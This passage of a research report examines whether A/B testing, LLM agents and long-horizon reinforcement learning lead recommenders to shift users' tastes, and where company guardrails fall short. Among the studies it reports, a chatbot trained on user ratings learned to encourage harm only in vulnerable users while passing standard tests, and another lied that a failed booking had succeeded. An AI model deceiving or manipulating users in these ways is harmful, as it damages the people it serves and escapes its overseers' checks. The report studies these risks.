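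The 7% depends on how large the true effects are relative to the error. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.03% instead of 0.1%, the winner would still appear to gain 0.19% but would actually gain only 0.016%, and fifty rounds would add less than 1%. The calculation also assumes that good ideas don't run out and that the gains add up.

Selection also accumulates side effects. Imagine that a typical variant raises or lowers the share of viewing that goes to political videos by 0.05 percentage points, and that variants that raise it are slightly more likely to raise watch time (a correlation of 0.2). The winner's true effect on watch time is 1.32 standard deviations above average, so its expected effect on the political share is

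0.2 · 1.32 · 0.05 ≈ 0.013 points

After fifty rounds, the share has risen by about 0.66 points, although nobody intended it. With no correlation, the changes would partly cancel, and the share would typically end up about 0.35 points above or below where it started.

### Designs, not plans for individuals

An A/B test favors changes that work quickly. Participants in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the long term* said that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, the average effect measured over a two-week test will be only 15% of the final one. A change that eventually adds 0.4% to daily users would then show a gain of 0.06%, and would probably lose to one that adds 0.1% immediately and never grows.

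A test on 1% of viewers can't measure how creators would respond if everyone got the new ranking, because creators keep almost the same audience. Short tests also overrepresent frequent users and miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test.

An A/B test compares averages across groups, which limits how much a company can learn from it. Picking one variant out of 20 provides at most 4.3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Fifty rounds provide at most about 216 bits, the amount needed to store 27 characters of plain text. That may be enough to improve a set of ranking weights, but it could not specify a separate plan for each of a million users.

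The variants can contain far more information, because engineers build their knowledge into them and some include a learning system. When a far-sighted ranker such as SlateQ beats a myopic one in a test, a company has reason to install it, and the ranker can then learn from billions of recorded reactions. Testing can therefore lead a company to adopt a ranker that plans, even though the testing process does no planning. It can also make a myopic ranker serve a goal several weeks away, as the outer loop did in the toy experiments of Krueger and colleagues.

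### How Google measured blindness to ads

Showing more ads on Google search raises revenue at once, but people who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore them, a change that ordinary tests missed. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls this ads blindness, and the opposite change, when people become more willing to click, ads sightedness.

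Running an ordinary test for longer did not solve the problem. The learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate effect, which also varies with the season and with other system updates. Even a small variation in the immediate effect can hide the learned one.

One remedy is a post-period. After the two groups have seen different versions for several months, both get the same version. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw earlier. But a team can measure this effect only after the test is over.

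The team's other method gives results while the test is running. Google recognizes a browser by its cookie, a small file stored on the user's device. One set of cookies gets version B every day for months. A second set gets B for only one day, and Google draws it afresh each day from a pool that otherwise gets A. Both sets see the same ads today but have different histories. With invented revenue figures and an unusually large learned effect, the comparison looks like this:

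| Group | Ads before today | Ads today | Revenue per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | A | A | $100 |
| Drawn today | A, almost always | B | $110 |
| Long-term group | B | B | $97 |

The immediate effect of B is a gain of $10 per 1,000 searches, and the learned effect is a loss of $13. A short test would show most of the gain and little of the loss, so the company would launch a change that eventually costs it $3 per 1,000 searches.

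The team measured ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along roughly the same exponential curve. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that whether users developed blindness (clicking less) or sightedness (clicking more) depended on the relevance of earlier ads and the quality of the pages they led to. The team then built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measurements, so that engineers could consider it without waiting months for each decision. The team had few examples to build the model from, because each study took about three months.

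These results reversed the usual conclusion that more ads bring in more money. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the team reports that both users and the business benefited. Google had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to include the long-term impact of showing an ad. The team measured user learning only for whole groups and used the results to adjust how Google scored individual ads, so it didn't need a model that planned ahead for each user.

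This is good evidence that a company can detect a slow change in its users and optimize for it. Advertising is an easy case, though, because a large change in the number of ads affects everyone in the same direction. The team found changes to page design much harder to model. Users' learning can also take longer than three months. *Evaluating for the long term* cites an experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effects of showing more ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

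### Predicting two months from two weeks

Few companies can wait months for every decision, so some use a surrogate index, which predicts a late outcome from one or more early ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined how well this works at Netflix. They used 200 tests of personalization algorithms, with 1,098 test groups in all. For each member they predicted the average daily value of a metric over 63 days from its values on the first 14:

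predicted average = β₀ + β₁·Y₁ + β₂·Y₂ + … + β₁₄·Y₁₄

Y₁ is the metric on day 1, and the β's are weights learned from earlier data. They then checked whether Netflix, if it launched only significant improvements, would have made the same decision with the prediction as with the full 63 days of data.

The decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the versions that the prediction favored, 79% also qualified after 63 days (the precision), and the prediction found 65% of all those that qualified (the recall). Together, these percentages imply roughly the following counts:

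| | Qualified at 63 days | Did not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Launched on the 14-day prediction | 68 | 18 |
| Not launched | 37 | 975 |

So only about one version in ten qualified. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because never launching anything would have matched the 63-day result about 90% of the time. Some agreement is also automatic, since the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. But no version the prediction supported significantly harmed the metric.

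Zhang and colleagues conclude that Netflix would probably gain more from short tests. Shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many, and Netflix would need only about 53% more tests to make up for the improvements that short tests miss. If it could fill all that capacity with equally good ideas, its total gain would be about 2.6 times as large (4 × 0.65). A method for estimating long-term effects can therefore give a company a reason to shorten its tests.

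Surrogates can stop working once a company optimizes for them. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds day-7 activity predicts day-60 activity, and then sends notifications every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but its relationship with day-60 activity no longer holds. The participants also distrusted complicated indices, because managers want to know why a number moved. Many found that the short-term value of the outcome itself was hard to beat as a surrogate.

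### Long-term holdouts

A holdout measures the combined effect of many launches. Since 2013 Facebook has kept a random group of users, 0.5% of the total in 2022, who see almost no ads. Some new users are assigned to this group when they sign up, so they have never had the normal version. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people inside and outside the group. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a set amount of money, and some of the offers were real.

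People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people in the holdout. The median sum people would accept to give up Facebook was $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study could reliably have detected a difference of $3.18 or more. Several of its authors worked at Meta, but the finding is a problem for any company that judges launches by time spent, because time spent fell noticeably while the value people placed on the service barely changed.

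Other holdouts measure the effect of ranking more directly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a group of Twitter users who had a chronological feed from 2016 onward and saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In a 2020 experiment, switching people to a mostly chronological feed reduced their time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. These figures combine the effects of the ranking models and of years of tested changes to them, so we can't tell from them how much came from each, or whether people's tastes changed.

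Long tests sometimes contradict short ones:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Less time spent | More use after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality terms from its ranking, including those against clickbait | About 0.4% more views after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months |

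In each case, a short test judged by activity alone would have favored the version with more interruptions or more low-quality content. Facebook's team found its notification result only because it had a hunch and kept the experiment going. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), people came to use Facebook more on their own when it interrupted them less. Pinterest's first penalty for abandoned posts also looked good initially but then drove less active users away.

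Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Most workshop participants did not consider them a widespread concern and thought published work exaggerates them because they are interesting. Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. More often the effect keeps its sign and changes in size. When Pinterest added badges, daily users rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. But the evidence is incomplete because companies run long tests mainly on their most important changes and usually stop a test early if its effect is very large.

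### Agents that propose and test rewards

Wang and colleagues describe language-model agents that now carry out most of the steps between proposal and launch at YouTube. The agent that designs rewards first queries users' logs for patterns, for example that videos people share also tend to get more watch time. It then writes a new reward function and has a ranker trained on it.

Comparing two rewards is harder than comparing two networks. A model that predicts only clicks will have a lower error than one that also predicts satisfaction, because its task is easier. The agent therefore checks how well the new ranker's scores match an outcome such as long watch time. Another agent decides each day which candidates to test live and which tests to stop. Both agents read a shared journal of past experiments, so a reward that did well on past data but failed with users affects later proposals.

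One successful reward multiplied the existing formula by a new factor for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. The agent chose from roughly 100 signals and combinations, including survey answers and retention metrics. This reward raised the main metric for that part of YouTube by 0.17% and a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. Language-model use cost about $20,000 over six months, so the cost of generating ideas is no longer much of a limit.

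The number of users still limits testing. If agents tested 200 variants in the earlier example instead of 20, each would get a tenth as many users, and the measurement error would rise from 0.1% to 0.32%. The variant with the best measured result would have a true gain of only 0.08%, less than the 0.13% from testing 20. The agents would do better to run ten separate tests of 20 variants, each on a different part of the system. Each winner would gain about 0.056%, and if the gains added up, the total of 0.56% would be more than four times the 0.13% from the original test.

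Screening variants on past data helps without using more traffic. If agents wrote 2,000 variants and scored them with a measure that has a correlation of 0.5 with the true effect, the 20 highest-scoring variants would have an average true gain of 0.13%. Choosing among those 20 in a live test would raise the expected gain to about 0.24%.

These calculations assume that the agents' ideas are as good as the engineers', which is uncertain. YouTube's agents tended to suggest tiny adjustments, such as raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.11, until engineers told them to include bolder proposals. *AutoRSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve recommenders, finds that most of their gains come from engineering refinements and that higher-level ideas remain rare. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several similar systems and warns that agents left to choose their own direction waste many resource-intensive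 trials. A larger language model clearly outperformed a smaller one in YouTube's tests, so proposals may well improve as models get better.

Automation does not lengthen the horizon, since the live metrics still take days or weeks to arrive. But an agent can search the logs for a change in users' habits that correlates with heavier use, write a reward that encourages that change, and run a live test to check whether it causes more use. Nobody has to suspect the link first. An agent could find and reward a change in users' tastes in the same way, although Wang and colleagues do not report one.

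### What guardrails and reviewers can stop

Companies can answer that people still control the process. At YouTube, engineers supply the initial idea and review the results of the live tests. The instructions for the agent that manages those tests include guardrails, such as a 1% limit on the rise in one metric. The other agents' proposals usually change only about ten lines of code, so a reviewer can read and understand them, unlike the parameters of a neural network. People also overrule short-term metrics. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms give substantial weight to quality in their rankings, which suggests that they accept some loss of engagement, at least in the short run.

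These safeguards work best against a single launch that does obvious damage. Suppose each launch worsens a guardrail metric by 0.05%, and the test measures the change with a standard error of 0.1%. A rule that blocks only statistically significant declines would block such a launch about 7% of the time. Fifty launches that got through would together worsen the metric by about 2.5%. A fixed allowance has a similar weakness if the baseline resets after every launch, since ten launches that each add the allowed 1% would together add more than 10%.

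Some of the outcomes that matter most to critics are very hard to measure in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues write that changes in ranking can affect how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom shift well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. A guardrail on polarization would therefore rarely block a launch. Reading the code would not help much either, because a reader can't tell from a line that rewards active engagement which videos will produce it or how those videos will affect viewers.

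A holdout is better suited to detecting gradual harm. If a group of users kept the ranker from before the fifty launches, a 2.5% decline would be easy to detect, and the company could survey both groups about their well-being or political views. But engineers have to keep the old version running, and some users miss out on improvements. Wang and colleagues report no such holdout for the changes that YouTube's agents have made.

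## What a longer horizon adds to a recommender's influence on users

A holdout can show how much a feed has changed its users, but not how much of that change comes from the recommender planning ahead. Measuring that requires comparing recommenders that differ only in horizon and are trained on the same reward. Few researchers have made this comparison, and most of those who did used simulated users.

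### Why the effect could go either way

Researchers disagree about whether a longer horizon strengthens or weakens a recommender's incentive to influence users. Krueger and colleagues favored short horizons to keep incentives to shift users hidden from the learner. Others have described cases where a one-step learner gains by influencing people, and cases where a long horizon removes that gain. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains how all of these researchers can be right.

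A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system that counts three steps can't learn a strategy that takes five. It also changes which kinds pay off. If n is the number of later steps that count, then without discounting

total gain = immediate gain + n · gain per later step

Suppose a post gives someone a new taste, and showing it loses 0.2 clicks now but adds 0.05 at every later step. Showing it increases total clicks only if n, the number of later steps counted, is above four. A clickbait post might gain 0.2 clicks now and lose 0.05 at each later step as the user loses trust in the feed, so showing it increases the total only if n is below four.

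The paper also proves a theorem for a simple case in which a user has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the recommender would earn more reward per step after the switch than any policy could earn without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the switch. The horizon may have to be very long, though. If the post added only 0.0001 clicks per later step, n would have to exceed 2,000.

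### A simulation that varies only the horizon

Carroll and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison. They trained two recommenders with the same RL algorithm and the same engagement objective, but set the discount factor to 0 for one and 0.99 for the other.

Tastes and items in their simulation are directions on a circle. The engagement from an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite. All users start with tastes near 130°. At each step the recommender chooses one of six mixes of content, and the user picks an item with probability

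P(item) ∝ share of the mix · exp(β · engagement)

The higher a user's β, the more reliably they pick what they like instead of choosing at random. Carroll and colleagues set β to 1 for users with tastes at 80° and to 4 for users at 270°. With a feed that offered every direction equally, average engagement would be about 0.45 for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for a user at 270°. Users at 270° are thus more predictable and nearly twice as engaged, which is the condition Russell's mechanism requires.

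Tastes change because users adapt to the feed. Each user expects future feeds to look like an exaggerated version of the current one, and tends to shift toward tastes that such a feed would satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues judged each recommender against two "safe shifts": the tastes users started with, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. They scored how well the items users picked under each recommender would have matched each set of tastes. The reward for two further recommenders, which they call penalized, included both scores.

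| Tastes used to score the items | Myopic | RL | Penalized myopic | Penalized RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

RL's total is 35% below the myopic recommender's, which is 40% below penalized RL's. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores can be negative and the totals include engagement, on which RL did best. The separate rows are more informative. The items users picked under RL had no net value when judged by the users' original tastes.

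Both unpenalized recommenders pushed users' tastes toward 270°, though the myopic one pushed much more weakly. With a random feed, most tastes drifted toward 80°. In this simulation, the longer horizon strengthened an influence that the myopic recommender already had.

The penalized recommenders show that the effect of a longer horizon depends on the reward. Lengthening the horizon lowered the total from 9.69 to 6.33 when the reward was engagement alone, but raised it from 12.90 to 16.05 when the reward included the penalty.

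### What depends on the simulated users

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate. If β were the same everywhere on the circle, no taste would yield more engagement than another, and the recommender would gain little by shifting users' tastes. The simulated users also have to pick an item at every step. They can't get annoyed and close the app, so the simulation omits the main risk that might restrain a long-horizon recommender.

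The random-feed baseline is debatable too. Using it means treating the drift toward 80° as harmless only because no recommender aimed for it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that building an objective on such a baseline means giving up on helping people improve their preferences.

A real company would not know the rules by which its users' tastes change. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a transformer on 7,500 simulated ten-step histories to infer users' tastes from their picks and predict how a new recommender would change those tastes. The learned model correctly ranked penalized RL above ordinary RL, but it overestimated ordinary RL. It estimated a total of 7.17 for an RL recommender trained entirely on its predictions, while the true total was 3.36. Carroll and colleagues report such estimates only for RL recommenders, so it is unclear whether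 the model's estimates would have distinguished a short horizon from a long one.

A different model of users gives a similar pattern. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) represents opinions as numbers between 0 and 1, and its recommender shows everyone the same item at each step. Engagement is higher the closer the item is to users' opinions. A short-sighted recommender shows an item at the average of current opinions. A far-sighted one plans ahead using an exact model of how opinions respond to the items shown.

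Their formulas imply that if two users don't influence each other, the stubborn one settles 20% of the way from their original opinion to the position shown, and the persuadable one 80%.

| | Position shown | Stubborn user | Persuadable user |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | – | 0 | 1 |
| Short-sighted recommender | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Far-sighted recommender | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The far-sighted recommender favors the stubborn user because the other user's opinion is easier to change. It shifts the persuadable user's opinion by 0.75, but the short-sighted recommender already shifts it by 0.64. With only one user, both recommenders would leave that user's opinion unchanged. The longer horizon matters here only because one item has to serve users who disagree, which doesn't happen in a fully personalized feed.

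### Whether more advanced algorithms manipulate more

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a benchmark to compare recommendation algorithms. They first show each simulated user every item by itself and record the chance of a click. The items with the highest chances are the user's favorites. They then compare each algorithm's lists with an unbiased ranking, which orders items by these initial preferences. If C is the click rate, F is the share of clicks that go to favorites, and u marks the unbiased ranking, the manipulation score is

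exp[ (F(u) − F) / (F(u) + F) + (C − C(u)) / (C + C(u)) ]

where negative terms count as zero. A score of 1 means no manipulation. If an algorithm raises the click rate from 20% to 24% while the share going to favorites falls from 80% to 60%, its score is 1.26.

On users modeled from web-search logs, the results were:

| Algorithm | Click rate | Clicks on favorites | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
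| DeepFM, which scores each item separately | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.122 |
| SetRank, which considers the whole list | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.138 |
| LambdaFM, which is DeepFM trained on pairs of items | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.154 |
| Perfect short-sighted optimizer | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.384 |

More advanced algorithms were not consistently more manipulative. SetRank predicted past data best and got the most clicks of the three learned algorithms, but LambdaFM scored higher on manipulation. The training data mattered more, since all three got more clicks overall but fewer on favorites when more of that data came from the perfect optimizer.

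That optimizer has an exact model of how users respond and tries every order of the five items on a page. Its horizon is a single list, yet it has by far the highest score. It gets extra clicks partly by placing a mediocre item first, which makes a similar but better one look more attractive. A more accurate user model and a more thorough search can therefore increase this kind of manipulation considerably without any planning.

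Zhu and colleagues also tested a planner in a simulated app where users stay longer when they see good items. For up to 20 rounds, the planner chose topics based on how many clicks they would bring over all the remaining rounds. It got fewer clicks than an unbiased recommender in the first nine rounds and more after that. It also changed users' rankings of their favorites by 0.0203 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0024 for the unbiased recommender.

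This eightfold difference overstates the effect of the horizon, because the unbiased recommender follows users' original tastes and does not try to maximize clicks. Two networks that predicted only the next click caused shifts of 0.0074 and 0.0140, with the larger shift coming from the one that took recent clicks into account. The planner's shift was about 1.5 to 3 times as large as theirs, though half of the networks' training data came from the planner. The planner also moved users toward topics with better items, a change they might well welcome.

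### Targeted manipulation with a horizon of one or two turns

Researchers can use chatbots to test how much manipulation a short-horizon reward can produce. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each conversation lasted one or two turns.

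In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then changed the setting so that only 2% of users responded well to encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2% from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

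A thumbs-up in the same turn was enough reward for the therapy chatbot to learn to target vulnerable users. It did need information that distinguished them from other users, and feeds have plenty of that. Still, the chatbot exploited traits that its users already had. A two-turn setting is closer to Russell's mechanism, because the chatbot persuaded undecided users to try something harmful, and their good experience with it raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, and it works in two turns only because the simulated users change so quickly.

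They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behavior. They attribute this to unstable training and still expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a longer horizon, since the learner may have been unable to use the extra steps.

Later work suggests that waiting longer before asking for a rating can make a chatbot more honest. In another of the 2024 experiments, the chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their ticket when the booking tool had failed. Users gave it a thumbs-up because they couldn't see the error. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback only after a simulation has shown the user the outcome of acting on the chatbot's advice. A user who had learned that they had no ticket would rate the lie very differently. The paper argues mathematically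 that such hindsight generally reduces misalignment.

### When planning ahead protects users

The same reasoning supports longer horizons for feeds. People who feel cheated by clickbait or tired of interruptions use a service less, so counting later use in a recommender's objective favors treating them better. Google's finding that people learn to ignore poor ads illustrates this kind of delayed loss.

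*Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021) illustrates this with simulated users who have fixed preferences but also enjoy novelty, which wears off as they see an item more often. A learner that judges items by short-run reward favors novel ones, while a learner that accounts for the effect of its own choices settles on what users like best. Because the recommender can't change users' fixed preferences, the simulation rules out manipulation in Russell's sense. Carroll and colleagues' simulation does let users change, but it doesn't let them leave.

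Twitter tested the protective argument on real users in a 33-day experiment with notifications. In *Should I send this notification?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that a myopic system will always send a notification, since the user might open it and has nothing to open if the system doesn't send one. Their RL policy also counts notifications that the user may open over the following days. It relies on a pattern in Twitter's logs, where users were more likely to open a notification after opening several in a row and less likely after ignoring several. Because only part of this pattern may be causal, the researchers tried several values for the causal share.

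The table shows changes relative to Twitter's existing hand-tuned rule. It compares policies that had the same daily limit on notifications.

| Daily limit | Policy | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Myopic | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Standard | RL | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| Raised by two | Myopic | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| Raised by two | RL | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |

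Under the same limit, the RL policy sent about a quarter fewer notifications than the myopic one, and users opened a larger share of them. The myopic policy led to more daily users, at least within 33 days, so a company that cared only about that number would have kept the more intrusive policy.

The RL policy has an incentive to influence users, and this leads it to interrupt them less. It holds back weak notifications partly to keep users in the habit of opening the ones it sends. This influence seems benign, but the policy would learn to build that habit whether or not it was good for the user.

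The threat of users leaving doesn't protect everyone, either. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. The recommender can't tell them apart at first, and users leave the first time they dislike a recommendation.

| | Chance that type 1 likes it | Chance that type 2 likes it |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | 95% | 10% |
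| Category B | 79% | 81% |

A myopic recommender shows category B, which 80% of users like on average. Someone who likes each item with probability p will like an average of p/(1 − p) items before leaving, so category B gets about 4.0 likes per user. Category A gets about 9.6 because type 1 users stay so long. The far-sighted recommender therefore shows A and loses 90% of type 2 users after a single item. Counting future use gives a service a reason to look after its most valuable users and sometimes to drive others away.

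Leaving is also no safeguard against changes that people enjoy at the time, as in Caleb Cain's case.

### What field tests have measured

Twitter's experiment is one of several that compared different horizons on real users. YouTube tested SlateQ, Spotify tested its podcast recommendations, and Pinterest tested a policy trained on simulated users. The companies measured viewing, listening, saves, opens and visits, but didn't report whether users' tastes changed. No published field test seems to have both varied the horizon and measured tastes.

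More broadly, *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that researchers have paid little attention to the long-term effects of different recommendation strategies, and that there is little published work on these effects in industry.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would randomly assign users of a real feed to versions of one ranker with the same network, candidates and reward but different horizons. If the reward were minutes watched, one version could count only the current video, another the rest of the day, and a third the next 30 days. A fourth group would get random choices from a pool of acceptable videos, to show how tastes develop without a ranker. Each version would have to learn only from its own group, because otherwise the short-sighted ranker would train on habits that the far-sighted one had caused.

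The test would need to run for many months, because the far-sighted version could learn from the full results of its choices only about five times in half a year.

To measure taste, the researchers could ask people to rate a fixed set of videos one at a time, much as Zhu and colleagues do with simulated users, and survey their political views. Clicks inside the feed can't be used for this, because they depend on what the ranker shows. The researchers would collect the ratings and survey answers before the test, several times during it, and again after everyone had spent a month or two on the same feed, to see whether any change lasted. They would also have to keep surveying people who quit, because a ranker that drove away everyone who disliked politics would otherwise seem to have made its users more political.

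The surveys could be fairly small. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two groups takes about 6,400 answers per group (16/0.05²), or roughly half that if earlier answers predict later ones well. The rankers would need far more users to learn from, probably millions.

Before the test begins, the researchers should record which tastes bring in the most viewing. If the manipulation hypothesis is right, users' tastes should move toward those, and furthest with the 30-day horizon. If tastes moved equally far under all three rankers but not in the random group, short-sighted ranking would be enough to explain the shift. If tastes in the far-sighted group stayed closest to those in the random group, the longer horizon would be protecting users.

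A finding of no difference would be informative only if the 30-day version had learned to use its longer horizon. The researchers could check this by measuring whether it produced more viewing over 30 days than the other versions. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that even a system built to plan may favor immediate rewards. Such a system could leave users' tastes unchanged only because it had not learned how to change them.
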